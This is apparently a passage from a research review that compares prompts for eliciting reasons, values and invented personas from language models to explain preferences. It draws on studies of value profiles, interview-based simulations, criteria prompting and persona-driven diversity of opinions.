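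Each participant then saw two summaries of their most and least valued qualities, one from the model with feedback and one from the same model without it, and judged which was more accurate. They also rated one prediction from each model. In the table, a positive number means the model with feedback did better.

| Domain and type of feedback | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference between summaries | Difference in prediction ratings |
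|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

These gains are over the named dimensions, whereas the gains of 8.1 and 6.8 points were over random directions. Feedback helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and helped less as it saw more.

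For films, affirm-or-remove feedback showed no sign of improving accuracy (a change of −0.7 points, p = 0.84). Oddly, participants still clearly preferred the summaries that used their feedback, and rated those models' predictions as more accurate.

The mismatch is somewhat wider than it appears in the table. The accuracy figures come from settings the researchers chose after the experiment, but participants judged summaries produced with the settings used during it. With the settings used during the experiment, feedback on films changed accuracy by +0.1 points in the affirm-or-remove group and +0.5 points in the five-level group, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. Both groups therefore preferred summaries from models that were not measurably better at predicting them.

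One explanation is that people liked seeing their own edits reflected in the summaries. Someone who has just removed "You love visual spectacle" several times will probably prefer a summary that leaves it out. Another explanation is that the summaries were right about people's lasting tastes, while the choices partly reflected their mood that day. Someone who loves serious drama may still want a comedy after a long day at work. As in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's pantry example, what someone picks isn't always the best evidence of what they value.

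The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, people can endorse an account of themselves that predicts their choices no better than the account they rejected. This matters for comparing the three prompts because a persona sketch gives readers more to recognize and like than a six-word phrase does. If participants preferred summaries built from persona sketches, we would still need to test whether those summaries predicted their choices.

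### Where a different framing could survive

There are no runs of the other two prompts, so we can only infer the effect of switching to one of them from how the pipeline works. Still, the design supports some fairly definite expectations.

Framing could first matter when the software merges reasons into themes. The software splits the reasons into batches that fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and then combines the results. If real persona sketches were as long as the prompt's sample answers, a thousand of them would need more batches than a thousand of the default's short phrases. Two sketches that express the same taste would then be more likely to land in different batches, and the software could put them in two small themes instead of one large one.

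A sketch can also contain several preferences, as the one about the person who stays late at work did. The merging step might count such a sketch under several themes or only under the most obvious one. Since themes are passed on in order of frequency, this choice could affect which dimensions the next step produces.

Condensation is probably the harder filter for details about a person, because it requires qualities that an option can have more or less of. A person's difficult childhood, for example, is not a quality of a film. Such details would therefore tend to disappear unless the model can translate them into qualities of the options. This seems easier for moral dilemmas than for wines, because a value such as loyalty can describe both a person and an action.

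Even a motive that was kept as a dimension might be useless. Suppose the values-grounded prompt led to separate dimensions for professional recognition and financial security. The model that scores the options is given only the description of an action, such as staying late for a promotion, and would probably rate that action high on both. If most actions that serve one motive also serve the other, the two dimensions would be nearly redundant, and people's choices could not show which motive they had, for the reason Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give.

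A new framing would be most likely to make a difference if it brought up a quality that the default reasons miss and that varies visibly between options. For dilemmas and films, the quality would also have to be captured by the ten dimensions along which the embeddings vary most. Those dimensions could leave out something that matters a great deal to people but barely shows up in the text.

The default pipeline also includes personas. During condensation, the model describes a "typical person" for each end of every dimension. For the privacy dimension, one is comfortable with public attention and the other values personal space and discretion. These descriptions mostly restate the quality they belong to, and they can't affect the scores because the prompt for scoring options leaves them out. But runs with the default and persona-sketch prompts would both end with short descriptions of people,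 so the effect of the framing would be much clearer in the thousand reasons, before any merging, than in the finished dimensions.

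## Why ask for values or for a kind of person instead?

Wojtowicz and colleagues give little argument for their two alternative prompts. Reasons to use them can be found in psychology, consumer research, and attempts to predict what particular people will say.

### From a taste to a value

Psychologists usually treat a value as more general than a taste. Milton Rokeach, in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), separated values that are ends, such as freedom or inner harmony, from values that are ways of behaving, such as being honest or broad-minded. Shalom Schwartz later proposed ten basic values, including achievement, security, tradition and benevolence, that he expected to find in every culture. A taste for slow films helps explain only which films someone watches, but a concern for security could affect which job they take, how they vote and where they spend their holidays.

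If that's right, a list of values should carry over between domains better than a list of tastes. It should also explain why two people with the same taste disagree about other things. Market researchers look for such explanations with an interview method called laddering. The interviewer asks which feature of a product matters to someone, then why it matters, and keeps asking why about each answer until the person has no further reason. The answers tend to move from the feature to its effect on the person, and then to a value. The two invented ladders below start from the same feature.

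| Step | First viewer | Second viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | The film is long and slow. | The film is long and slow. |
| Why does that matter? | I get to know the characters properly. | I put my phone away for three hours. |
| And why does that matter? | I start to see why they behave as they do. | I sleep better and feel calmer the next day. |
| And that? | It makes me slower to judge people. | I don't want to live in a constant rush. |
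| Value | Broad-mindedness | Inner harmony |

The default prompt would probably produce the same reason for both viewers, something like "Drawn to slow-paced storytelling". But they might well choose differently between a long biography of an unpleasant politician and an evening of quiet music, and only their values suggest why. The values-grounded prompt has the model start with those values.

In a laddering interview, though, a real person answers at every step and can say that they have no further reason. The values-grounded prompt requires a value or a life experience every time, even though some people may like slow films for no deeper reason.

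Climbing the ladder also has a drawback, because a value that bears on more choices tends to settle fewer of them. In the childcare dilemma, someone devoted to their family could stay late for the income or go home to keep the promise. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, similarly find one-word values such as "freedom" uninformative. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with a dear friend will check that it's open and that it allows an intimate conversation, but they cherish only the intimacy.

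Klingefjord and colleagues used this definition in an early attempt to elicit values by conversation. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI model should respond to three divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot turned what each participant found important into a "values card". One participant's criterion was whether the response could help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience, which is much easier to act on than "tradition". The participants then judged which of two values was wiser for a given request. These judgments form a moral graph, which links each value to the ones that people considered wiser in the same context.

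Here, unlike in the informant task, the chatbot asks the questions and people supply the values. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process. That figure measures endorsement, and the film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that people can endorse a summary of themselves that predicts their choices no better than another summary does.

Taylor's definition also makes the default and values-grounded prompts less distinct. One of the default prompt's sample answers, "Values historical authenticity and period detail", describes a criterion used in choice, and for a viewer who loves history it may well be more than instrumental. The moral graph also ties its values to particular contexts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that values are useful because they apply everywhere.

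### How much do values help to predict?

The best quantitative evidence comes from a proxy task. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model some of a person's ratings, such as whether comments were hateful, and asked for a bulleted list of values or beliefs the person might hold. They let the model speculate and asked for beliefs general enough to apply in other situations. A second model then used this list, called a value profile, to predict the person's other ratings.

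The researchers trained this predictor on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. For comparison, they trained predictors that received the person's demographic answers, some of their actual ratings, or nothing about them.

To measure how much each kind of description helped, they used the probability, p, that the predictor gave to the rating the person chose. The loss is the average of −log(p), so better predictions have a lower loss. In a survey of American political opinions, the loss was 0.987 with no information about the person and 0.870 with a value profile. The difference, 0.117, is the profile's usable information. It corresponds to a rise in the typical probability of the person's chosen rating from about 37% to 42%. With up to 32 example ratings instead of a profile, the loss was 0.829, which is 0.158 lower than with no information. The profile therefore kept 0.117/0.158,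 or 74%, of the usable information in the ratings.

The table gives the share of correct predictions on three of the larger datasets, using profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024.

| What the predictor received | Political opinions | Hate speech | Toxicity in chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 52.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| All demographic answers | 61.0% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
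| Value profile | 60.3% | 74.8% | 75.7% |
| Profile and demographics | 62.4% | 75.0% | 75.4% |
| Example ratings (up to 32; 16 for toxicity) | 62.3% | 76.3% | 77.0% |

Demographics did not help on the two moderation tasks, and they did slightly better than profiles on political opinions. But the demographic answers in the opinion survey included political ideology, which alone accounted for 0.091 of the 0.128 in usable information that they provided. Ideology is much closer to a value than to a fact about someone's background. The answers that Sorensen and colleagues class as identity provided only 0.015.

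So a description of someone's outlook seems to predict their judgments better than a description of their background. This supports the values-grounded prompt more than the persona-sketch prompt, which asks for both outlook and background. It doesn't show that values carry over between domains, because each profile came from the same kind of ratings it was used to predict. The toxicity profiles contain items such as "Narrow definition of toxicity", which is an opinion about the task, roughly at the level of the default prompt's tastes, and wouldn't help predict someone's choice of film.

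Some evidence supports thinking in terms of kinds of people. Sorensen and colleagues sorted the raters into a small number of groups, each with one shared profile, by matching each rater to the profile that best fitted their example ratings. For toxicity, eight shared profiles predicted slightly better than a separate profile for each person (76.9% correct against 75.7%). When they used four groups, the mix of age, gender, race, education and country was almost the same in each. The groups differed in how much offensive language they tolerated, which a vivid biography could easily hide.

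Sorensen and colleagues also ran one test on reasons, using a small British dataset in which people had written a few sentences to justify their opinions. A person's earlier answers helped the model predict the wording of new justifications, but value profiles and demographics did not help significantly. The researchers suggest that the earlier answers may have helped by revealing writing style, and that the dataset, with about 3,100 ratings, may have been too small. The evidence that value profiles help comes from predicting ratings, and we can't assume that it extends to the reasons people give.

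Another test used Schwartz's ten values instead of free text. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) predicted which of two Reddit comments received more net votes from its community. It used 19 attributes, of which ten are Schwartz's values and nine concern style, such as humor and politeness. A large model rewrote comments to show more or less of each attribute, and small models learned from these rewrites to detect the attributes. The main predictor then learned how much weight each community gives each attribute.

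The predictor was right 83.7% of the time on average with no attributes. Adding the values raised this to 84.4%, and adding the style attributes raised it to 84.5%. Adding both raised it to 84.9%, so the values added 0.4 points on top of style. In a humor community, style raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, while values raised it only to 88.6%.

The gain may understate how much values matter, because a predictor trained on thousands of comments could learn a community's values without labels. Still, Schwartz's list adds little for a researcher who already has good information about style. The values here also describe the comments, and the votes come from whole communities, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a person's own values predict their choices.

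### What a portrait can hold

The case for personas starts with the details that a value word leaves out. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) includes a life story, written by a language model, whose narrator remembers going hungry as a child. The day before payday, his mother would spend his whole allowance at the grocery store because she couldn't resist the long-stemmed roses. He would rather have had bread and milk, but he kept quiet because he didn't want to take the roses away from her. "Family" would be a fair label for the value here, but it omits the hunger and the silence, and we can't tell from it whether he now saves every dollar or buys flowers.

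Moon and colleagues argue that a long life story narrows down who the speaker could be, even in traits that nobody thought to ask about. This seems plausible, and a test on real people partly supports it.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer spoke to each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money, and wrote a brief paragraph about their background and personality. The researchers then had a language model answer survey questions as each participant. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from 2026.

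| What the model received | Correct answers on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Demographic labels | 60.4% |
| Paragraph written by the participant | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have scored 59.3%, and participants repeated their own answers only 79.5% of the time two weeks later. With an interview, the model scored about halfway between these two figures.

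(Older accounts of this study give higher figures because they divide by the participants' consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cites 85% for interviews and about 70% for demographics, while *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites 83% and 74% from a later version. The same division applied to the current results gives about 87% and 76%. The advantage of interviews has thus varied between roughly 9 and 15 points.)

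The most relevant result for the persona-sketch prompt is that the short paragraphs predicted no better than demographic labels, even though they were true and written by the people they described. A sketch of two or three sentences by a model that has never interacted with the person is unlikely to predict better.

The story form doesn't seem to matter much either. Ordinary survey answers worked as well as interviews. When Park and colleagues had a model reduce the interviews to bullet points that kept the facts and dropped the speaker's manner, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. With a random 80% of each transcript deleted, accuracy was still 67.1%.

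Relevant facts helped, though the model sometimes had to reason from them. For instance, if a participant mentions being enrolled in school, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. Although the researchers had removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, the interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten.

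Park and colleagues also come closer than Sorensen and colleagues to testing whether knowledge of a person carries over between domains. Interviews about people's lives helped to predict their attitudes and personality scores, but not their choices in economic games, such as how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error for the games was 0.27 with demographics alone, 0.29 with interviews and surveys together, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. This result is a serious problem for using values or portraits to explain choices. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behavior when incentives are involved.

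### Real people and invented ones

A value profile summarizes ratings that someone gave, and an interview records what someone said. The persona-sketch prompt gives the model two options but no information about a person, so the model has to invent one. Success with profiles and interviews is therefore weak evidence that invented sketches work.

Moon and colleagues asked language models to "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 invented life stories. They then asked the model demographic questions many times after each story to estimate the narrator's likely age, education and other traits. They used these traits to match the stories to the people in three Pew Research Center surveys, and had the model answer the survey questions after reading a matched story. The distribution of answers was up to 18% closer to the real one than with earlier methods, and measures of consistency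 improved by up to 27%.

These gains apply to groups, because an invented narrator can be a plausible member of the American public but has no real counterpart whose answers he should reproduce. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform built on this method, and Park and colleagues both draw on questions from the American Voices Project, an interview study of Americans. Park and colleagues put the questions to real people, while *Anamnesis* has a language model write the answers.

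An informant task calls for a plausible crowd, not a prediction about one person, so the group result is more encouraging for the persona-sketch prompt. But Moon and colleagues generated their stories with base models, which have not gone through post-training. In their experience, models trained to follow instructions are "completely unsuitable" and give short, evasive and vague life stories. The weights-to-words software uses an instruction-trained model. Newer models may have improved, and a two-sentence sketch is easier to write than an autobiography, so the quality of the sketches would need checking. Separate tests are needed for how the sketches affect the variety of the reasons and whether they introduce a slant.

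Asking a model to invent details can still make sense, because a researcher can discard them and keep any new preference they led to. Similarly, a novelist doesn't learn new facts by inventing a character, but may think of a motive that wouldn't have come up in a list of tastes.

### The case for short reasons

The ladder also helps explain why the default prompt suits the weights-to-words method. The bottom step is a feature of the film, and the higher steps concern the viewer. The software can estimate from a plot summary whether a film is slow, but whether the film contributes to someone's inner harmony depends on who is watching. Reasons near the bottom of the ladder are therefore easier to score.

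Phrases without values attached are also easier to merge. If two viewers each get a phrase about slow storytelling, the phrases obviously belong together. If the model had added "broad-mindedness" to one and "inner harmony" to the other, merging them would discard the values the researcher asked for, while keeping them apart would treat the viewers' shared taste as two different ones.

Short reasons also leave less room for invention, because each deeper reason the model adds is a guess when there is no real person to ask. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem even for profiles based on real ratings, since several values could explain the same ratings and the model may pick one arbitrarily.

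Shortening a text can leave out something useful. The bullet-point interviews lost very little, but *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports that a persona summary predicted people's answers less well than the full record did, in a dataset of 2,058 people who each answered 500 questions. In both cases, however, the longer text held more facts about a real person, whereas a longer invented reason only holds more of what the model made up.

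A researcher who also wants the explanation could ask for the taste and the value on separate lines. The software could then merge and score the tastes as it does now, and keep the values as hypotheses to test with real viewers in a laddering interview.

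## Do values or personas make the reasons more varied?

More varied reasons could help the weights-to-words method by covering qualities, such as a film's music, that the default reasons miss. Two experiments looked for this variety, one by asking models for the values behind each opinion and the other by giving them increasingly detailed personas.

### Naming what matters before giving the reason

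Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, gave a model a statement, such as "It's okay to have privacy", and asked for as many opinions as possible that different people might hold. Each opinion needed a stance (agree or disagree) and a reason. A second version of the prompt also asked for the criteria behind each opinion, in a word or short phrase. For example, the criteria might be "security" and "protection" for someone who agrees, and "transparency" and "trust" for someone who disagrees.

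The idea comes partly from Rokeach's work on values and partly from debating, where a good speaker often builds a case around one theme. The model writes the criteria before the reason, so it has to choose a theme first. The opening "Someone with" in the values-grounded prompt could work similarly.

The researchers used 500 statements about social norms and 67 claims from a Reddit debating forum. Most versions of the prompt included one worked example, a list of ten opinions on whether swearing is rude. The reasons in that example were the same with and without criteria, so this comparison is much cleaner than one between Wojtowicz and colleagues' three prompts would be. Hayati's team also measured the mean pairwise distance between the reasons alone, so the criteria words couldn't raise it directly.

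| Model | Social norms, no criteria | Social norms, criteria | Debate claims, no criteria | Debate claims, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.195 | 0.267 | 0.153 | 0.205 |
| Mixtral | 0.266 | 0.319 | 0.135 | 0.191 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.287 | 0.310 | 0.237 | 0.283 |
| Llama 3 | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o | 0.353 | 0.355 | 0.348 | 0.376 |
| GPT-4 | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.378 |
| GPT-4, no worked example | 0.318 | 0.289 | 0.267 | 0.241 |

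Criteria made the weakest models' reasons much more varied. On social norms, the distance between GPT-3's reasons rose by 37%, while GPT-4's rose by 1%. Without a worked example, criteria made GPT-4's reasons less varied on both sets of statements. Hayati and colleagues suspect that the word "criteria" confused the model without an example.

The worked example increased the variety of GPT-4's reasons far more than the criteria did. On social norms, adding the example raised the distance by 0.070 without criteria and by 0.103 with them, whereas adding criteria to the prompt with the example raised it by only 0.004. With five examples, the models followed them more closely, and their reasons were less varied than with one.

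All these models are old, the newest dating from 2024. If the pattern in the table continued, criteria would do little for a 2026 model, but the pattern isn't perfectly regular, since GPT-4o gained clearly on the debate claims. *AutoJourn* (2026), which describes a system for writing news summaries, used a criteria-based prompt with GPT-4o to generate six opinions per statement and reports greater distances than any model reached in the earlier study. The earlier study also tested GPT-4o with criteria, so some other difference in the set-up must explain the greater distances, perhaps the wording or the smaller number of opinions.

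People's judgments of diversity also did not match the measured distances. Hayati and colleagues showed crowd workers two sets of GPT-3.5's opinions on the same side of a statement, one written with criteria and one without, and asked which was more diverse. By majority vote, the set with criteria won 59 of 100 comparisons on social norms but only about 27 of 60 on debate claims, even though the measured gain from criteria was twice as large on debate claims. Over both kinds of statement, the set with criteria won about 54% of the time. So even where criteria clearly increased the distance between reasons, people may not have noticed more ideas.

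### How the models compared with human writers

To see how many different ideas GPT-4 could produce on each statement, the researchers asked it for one opinion and then for more in steps, up to 20. GPT-4 then grouped the criteria words that meant the same thing, and the researchers counted the groups. On social norms, the median was 8 groups for agreeing opinions and 7 for disagreeing ones. On whether a text was hate speech, the medians were only 4 and 5. The number of reasons worth asking for therefore depends on the topic. The default prompt asks for five reasons per side, so researchers studying moral dilemmas might benefit from asking for a few more.

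Crowd workers wrote opinions on many of the same statements, giving at least three for each side regardless of their own view. GPT-4 extracted the criteria from these opinions and grouped them in the same way.

| Statements | Side | Human groups | GPT-4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Agree | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Social norms | Disagree | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Debate claims | Agree | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Debate claims | Disagree | 11.0 | 8.3 |

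The human averages seem to combine the opinions of several workers per statement, because in a separate comparison one person usually had fewer groups than GPT-4, while two people together had at least as many. One list from a 2023 model was thus about as varied as the opinions of two crowd workers. That is impressive for a single list, but much less varied than the large, diverse crowd that the default prompt tells a model to imagine.

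The human data also have problems. Most of the writers were white and had a bachelor's degree. One published example uses the statement that parents are nearly always to blame when a child struggles at school, but the human reasons listed under "agree" all argue that parents are often not to blame. If this happened often, the counts for each side would be unreliable.

The models and the people also emphasized different criteria. When people agreed with a social norm, they most often mentioned trust, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 most often mentioned respect. When people disagreed, they most often mentioned personal growth, followed by cultural norms, communication, privacy and honesty, while the models emphasized freedom and autonomy. The disagreeing opinions written by the models therefore tended to object to being told what to do, while people's objections were more specific. GPT-4's most frequent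 criteria overlapped with the most frequent human ones by 46% for agreeing opinions and 40% for disagreeing ones. These figures may overstate the similarity, since GPT-4 also chose the words that summarized the human opinions.

### From an occupation to a biography

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested assigned personas on seven chat models available in spring 2026. The test used 100 questions that invite opinions, all taken from real conversations with a chatbot. One was why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women and how they can get over it.

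The personas describe 20 invented people, each at four levels of detail. At the lowest level, one of them is described only as an elementary school teacher. The second level identifies her as Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman who teaches in Atlanta. The third adds her education, income, marriage, religion and politics, for a total of about 60 words. The fourth adds a biography of about 150 words covering her family, her eleven years of teaching and her tutoring business. Each model answered every question once with each persona and, for comparison, 20 times with no persona.

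The model is asked to stand in for Sarah Johnson, who is not a real person, so its answers can't be checked against what she thinks. The experiment only measures how much the 20 answers differ.

Yao first had a language model break each answer into separate statements that someone could agree or disagree with, because comparing whole answers would have mixed up opinions with tone and length. The model left out facts, practical advice and self-introductions such as "As a teacher, my focus is...". Yao checked 398 of the extracted statements by hand and judged that the model had extracted 98.2% of them correctly.

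An encoder then turned each statement into an embedding. Besides the mean pairwise distance, Yao counted categories of opinion. The procedure starts with every statement in its own category and keeps merging the two most similar categories until every pair has an average cosine similarity below 0.65. The counts depend heavily on this threshold, so they are only useful for comparing one prompt with another. For the DeepSeek model with no persona, the average count per question is 61 categories at a threshold of 0.55 and 183 at 0.75.

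A longer list of opinions will also tend to contain more categories, just as a larger catch of fish tends to contain more species. Ecologists correct for this by rarefaction, which means comparing random samples of the same size. Yao drew 30 such samples for each question and averaged the counts. The correction can reverse a result:

| DeepSeek, average per question | No persona | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
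| Opinions | 328 | 152 |
| Categories before correction | 114 | 107 |
| Categories after correction | 60 | 80 |

Before correction, the occupation seems to reduce variety slightly. In samples of equal size, it increases the number of categories by a third.

Mean pairwise distance doesn't need this correction, because adding more opinions of the same kind leaves the average distance about the same. It came out as follows:

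| Model | No persona | Occupation | Name and basic demographics added | Income, religion, politics and more added | Biography added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.598 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.676 | 0.702 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.629 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.597 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.626 | 0.654 | 0.651 | 0.658 | 0.665 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.705 |
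| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.535 | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.607 | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.681 | 0.695 |
| Average | 0.599 | 0.659 | 0.652 | 0.655 | 0.672 |

On average, the one-sentence occupation accounted for about four fifths of the total gain in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and place raised variety for DeepSeek and Llama, lowered it for Gemini, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi, and made no clear difference for the other two models. The next set of facts had little effect. Adding the biography then raised variety somewhat in all seven models, but reasons from GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi were still no more varied with a full biography than with only an occupation.

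Yao suggests that an occupation calls up a wide range of associations, while demographic details push the model toward a stereotype or toward keeping the character consistent. That could be right, but the occupation prompt, as printed, also ends with "Respond from that perspective", and the fuller personas don't. That instruction may explain some of the occupation prompt's advantage over the demographic version.

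The way a prompt introduces a person can also affect how varied the answers are. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared ways of conveying demographic groups to a model, then asked for self-descriptions. For most of the models, prompts that used names or an interview format gave more varied self-descriptions. Yao's demographic version adds a name and several other details, so the experiment can't show which of them reduced variety in three of the models.

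Personas also led the models to give fewer opinions. In the six models with published counts, the average number per question fell from 338 with no persona to 204 with a biography. After correction for sample size, the biography still gave 13% to 61% more categories than no persona, depending on the model, and the increase was statistically significant in six of the seven models. The drop in volume is a drawback for someone who wants as many ideas as possible from 20 answers. For example, DeepSeek and Llama produced slightly fewer categories in total with an occupation than with no persona. The drop matters less for the prompts of Wojtowicz and colleagues, which fix the number of reasons at five per side.

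### Is a classroom example a new opinion?

The reasons may be less varied than these results suggest. In one statement extracted from answers about assertive women, a model with no persona wrote that people often misread assertiveness as aggression. With a teacher's biography, it wrote that girls who speak up in class get called bossy, while boys get called leaders. The second statement mentions a classroom, so its embedding is probably some way from the first, but both make much the same point, that people take assertiveness badly when it comes from a woman or a girl.

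The extraction step removes sentences like "As a teacher, I see this every day" but keeps the original wording of opinions as far as possible, so details from a persona's life can remain in them. The measured gain in variety therefore mixes new opinions with familiar opinions in new settings.

Yao ran a small test in which human judges compared 42 pairs of answers, with two judges per pair. The judges weren't told which persona had produced which answer. Yao asked them to pick the answer with the broader range of viewpoints, and not to count biographical detail unless it added a new point.

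| Comparison | Occupation broader | Fuller persona broader |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation against demographics | 38.1% | 28.6% |
| Occupation against biography | 44.0% | 27.4% |

In most of the remaining judgments, the judge found the two answers about the same. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the two judges of a pair often disagreed. Still, the second row conflicts with the embeddings, which show more variety with a biography in five of the seven models. If the judges were right, most of the variety that the biography recovered was biographical detail.

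The judges never compared answers given with an occupation to answers given without a persona, which is the comparison with the largest measured gain. They also saw single answers, while the main result concerns how 20 answers differ from one another. A teacher's answer and a nurse's answer could be equally broad and still differ more than two answers given without personas. So the embeddings are the only evidence for the gain from an occupation. That gain is at least consistent, since it appeared in all seven models and in every random half of the questions that Yao checked.

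### More people or more detail

Yao concludes that if an occupation is nearly enough, a researcher with a limited budget might do better to add people than to write longer biographies. Yao split the 20 people with biographies into random groups of five. On average, 59% to 82% of the categories in one group, depending on the model, had no close match in another, so each new group seemed to bring mostly new opinions.

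Some of this is chance. When Yao randomly split the opinions from answers without personas, all given to the same prompt, into two halves, about 29% of the categories in one half were missing from the other. That split used several times as many opinions as a group of five people gives, and smaller samples share fewer of their categories, so the baseline for the groups is probably above 29%. It would have to be much higher to explain the whole result.

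A second measure, the growth in the effective number of distinct opinions when two sets are combined, doesn't favor adding people. In each of the six models with this comparison, combining two groups of five added slightly less than combining the demographic and biography versions of all 20 people. The groups were smaller, so this isn't quite a fair comparison either. It seems safe to say that more people widen the range of opinions, but how much better this is than adding detail is less certain.

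Going from 5 people to 20 hardly changed the mean pairwise distance, even though the larger set covered many more categories. A researcher who looked only at the distance would wrongly conclude that the other 15 people added little.

### Cheaper ways to get variety

Yao also tried several changes that need no invented people. One was raising the temperature, which makes a model more likely to pick less probable words. The table shows the change in mean pairwise distance compared with the plain prompt. It covers the six models with full results, except that Kimi has no temperature result.

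| Change | Lowest gain | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | +0.001 | +0.004 |
| "Please consider diverse perspectives when responding" | +0.001 | +0.015 |
| A sentence saying that people vary in age, income, politics and so on | −0.003 | +0.011 |
| Five personality descriptions used in turn | +0.007 | +0.040 |
| Follow-up question asked twice, no persona | +0.044 | +0.062 |
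| Occupation | +0.028 | +0.085 |

A higher temperature changes the words more than the ideas. On the question about assertive women, the answers at the two temperatures opened almost identically, with the same mix of "socialization, unconscious bias, and personal insecurity". Asking the model to consider diverse perspectives did little more to vary the ideas. Each answer may then cover several viewpoints, but they can be the same ones every time.

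The follow-up question was "What else do you think about this topic?" On average, asking it increased variety about four fifths as much as giving the model an occupation did, and for Grok and Llama it increased variety more. Models seem to give different reasons when their earlier answers are in context, even without a persona. The default prompt asks for ten reasons in a single list, so the model writes every reason after the first with the earlier ones in context, much as it would when answering a follow-up. The list may therefore already contain some of the variety that personas add to separate answers.

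Explicitly asking for novelty can make responses less varied, though. In another of Yao's experiments, five personas with biographies discussed each question for three rounds. When the prompt told them in the later rounds to contribute something substantively different, the mean pairwise distance fell from 0.723 to 0.680. Yao thinks the personas responded by adding caveats and conditions to positions already stated. A researcher who asks for twenty distinct reasons why someone would prefer a parody could likewise get narrower versions of the same reason, such as a taste for irreverent humor followed by a taste for irreverent humor about history.

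Different procedures also elicit different opinions. In the same study, about 80% of the categories from group discussions had no close match among those from separate interviews with the same five people, and vice versa. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) reports that asking about controversial social norms in several languages increased the variety of views more than the other methods it tested. A researcher who cares mainly about coverage may do best by pooling answers from several prompts, which would make the choice between default, values-grounded and persona-sketch prompts less important.

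### What carries over to the three prompts

The study by Hayati and colleagues is the closer match for the values-grounded prompt. Both set an informant task, ask for reasons on two sides of a question, and have the model write down something about values before or along with the reason. But Hayati and colleagues' prompt asks for criteria, which needn't be values. In one worked example, on whether to let people eat in your car, the criteria include "odor", "stains" and "resale value", which belong near the bottom of a laddering interview. In another, GPT-3 gave "nudist" and "beach" as the criteria for the claim that nudists should go to a nudist beach. The criteria prompt also doesn't ask what kind of person holds the opinion or what happened in their life.

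The word "values" alone therefore probably would not make a large difference to the variety of the model's reasons. The weights-to-words software uses Qwen3-32B, which is far more capable than GPT-3, and the two most capable models in the study gained almost nothing from criteria on social norms. The values-grounded prompt also comes with two sample answers, so it is closer to the condition with a worked example than to the one without, where criteria did harm.

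Yao's experiment is less relevant to the persona-sketch prompt than the word "persona" suggests. Yao wrote the 20 personas in advance and chose them to differ in age, race, region and politics, so much of the variety came from outside the model. With the persona-sketch prompt, the model writes its own sketches, and if it keeps inventing the same thoughtful professional, ten sketches won't provide ten different points of view.

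Occupations account for most of the gain in variety, which suggests a prompt that Wojtowicz and colleagues don't include. A researcher could list varied occupations and ask why a nurse, a farmer or an accountant might choose each film, still limiting each reason to a short phrase. This would keep the informant task and the format that the software handles best, but the researcher, rather than the model, would choose the people. It isn't known whether the gain would persist when the task changes.

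### Variety is not accuracy

Every measure in these experiments gives higher scores to reasons that differ more, whether or not anyone holds them. Suppose a model gives five reasons for choosing *The Color Purple*, and every pair is at a distance of 0.3, so the mean pairwise distance is also 0.3. If the model replaced one reason with "Prefers titles that come late in the alphabet", at a distance of 0.9 from the other four, six pairs would still be at 0.3 and four would be at 0.9. The mean would rise to (6 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.9)/10 = 0.54. The list would be nearly twice as varied by this measure, even though its reasons would be worse overall. Yao acknowledges that the measures could reward implausible or irrelevant opinions.

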